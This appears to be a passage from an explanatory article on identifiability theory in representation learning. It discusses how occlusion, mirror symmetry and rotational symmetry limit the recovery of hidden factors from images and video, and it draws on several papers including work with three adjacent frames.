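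Whitney links the break at the frontal view in the azimuth component of the 2015 face model to mirror symmetry, suggesting that the encoder had learned a kind of switch between the two sides of the face. A face turned slightly to the left is nearly the mirror image of one turned slightly to the right, so the network may have learned how far the face had turned and marked the side with a jump. The geometry does not require a jump there, as it would for a full circle, since a single number can pass smoothly from left through the front to right. Whitney did not test the explanation, but if it is correct, better training might remove the break, which no amount of training could do for a full circle in one component.

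### Factors hidden from view

Occlusion breaks a premise of most of the theorems, including those of Locatello and colleagues, Klindt and colleagues, and Lachapelle and colleagues. The proofs compare the true factors with the learned code for the same image, so every image must determine its factors. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. When the ball is completely hidden, it could be behind either the tree or the robot, so the image doesn't determine its position.

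Partial occlusion has the same effect on a smaller scale. When the 2015 network rotated a chair whose sides were hidden, it added arms that the chair did not have. Whitney describes this as a guess about the hidden parts. The guess was plausible, but no code computed from that one picture could have contained information about whether the chair had arms.

In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) leave a trained video generator unchanged and train only a small network to extract the factors from its internal features. Their guarantee still requires different states of the scene to produce different features, which fails for the hidden ball. They tested the method on a simulated walking robot and on videos from *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of about 3 million simulated frames that lets users choose how the factors depend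 on one another. In several systems, recovery was nearly perfect when scored for blocks of factors, but a high block score does not show that the method separated the factors within each block. Sandilya and colleagues warn that it may recover mixtures or blocks instead of individual factors when its assumptions hold only roughly.

More frames can help if the ball was visible shortly before or after. If it was 2 metres along its path two frames ago and 3 metres along one frame ago, it is probably now at 4 metres, behind the tree. Lachapelle and colleagues expect that a model could infer the position this way, at least approximately, but leave the theory to future work. The inference fails if the ball stopped or bounced while hidden, or if it was hidden in every frame.

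In *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove what three adjacent frames can guarantee when random noise, such as falling snow, affects each frame. In the simplest case, each hidden state depends only on the previous one. Given the present state, the previous, present and next frames are then independent of one another, so they act as three separate measurements of it. For these measurements to be as informative as the proof requires, different distributions of the present state must lead to different distributions of the next frame, and a similar condition must connect the previous frame with the next. Any two states must also differ in how probable they make some present frames.

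The last condition rules out the hidden ball, because the present frame looks the same whether the ball is behind the tree or the robot. The theorem therefore covers snow that obscures different parts of the scene at random, but not a solid object that completely hides another. It also recovers the state only as a block, so the factors may still be mixed. To separate them, Li and colleagues need further assumptions about how the factors influence one another over time.

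A third frame would add little new information for SlowVAE. In its model, each frame depends only on the one before, so three frames provide two steps instead of one. Klindt and colleagues note that methods concerned with how the steps change, such as whether a movement continues in a straight line, need at least three frames.

A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so no number of frames is enough to determine its labelled angle. A clip can show that the square has turned by 5 degrees since the previous frame, but not whether it started at 10 degrees or 100.
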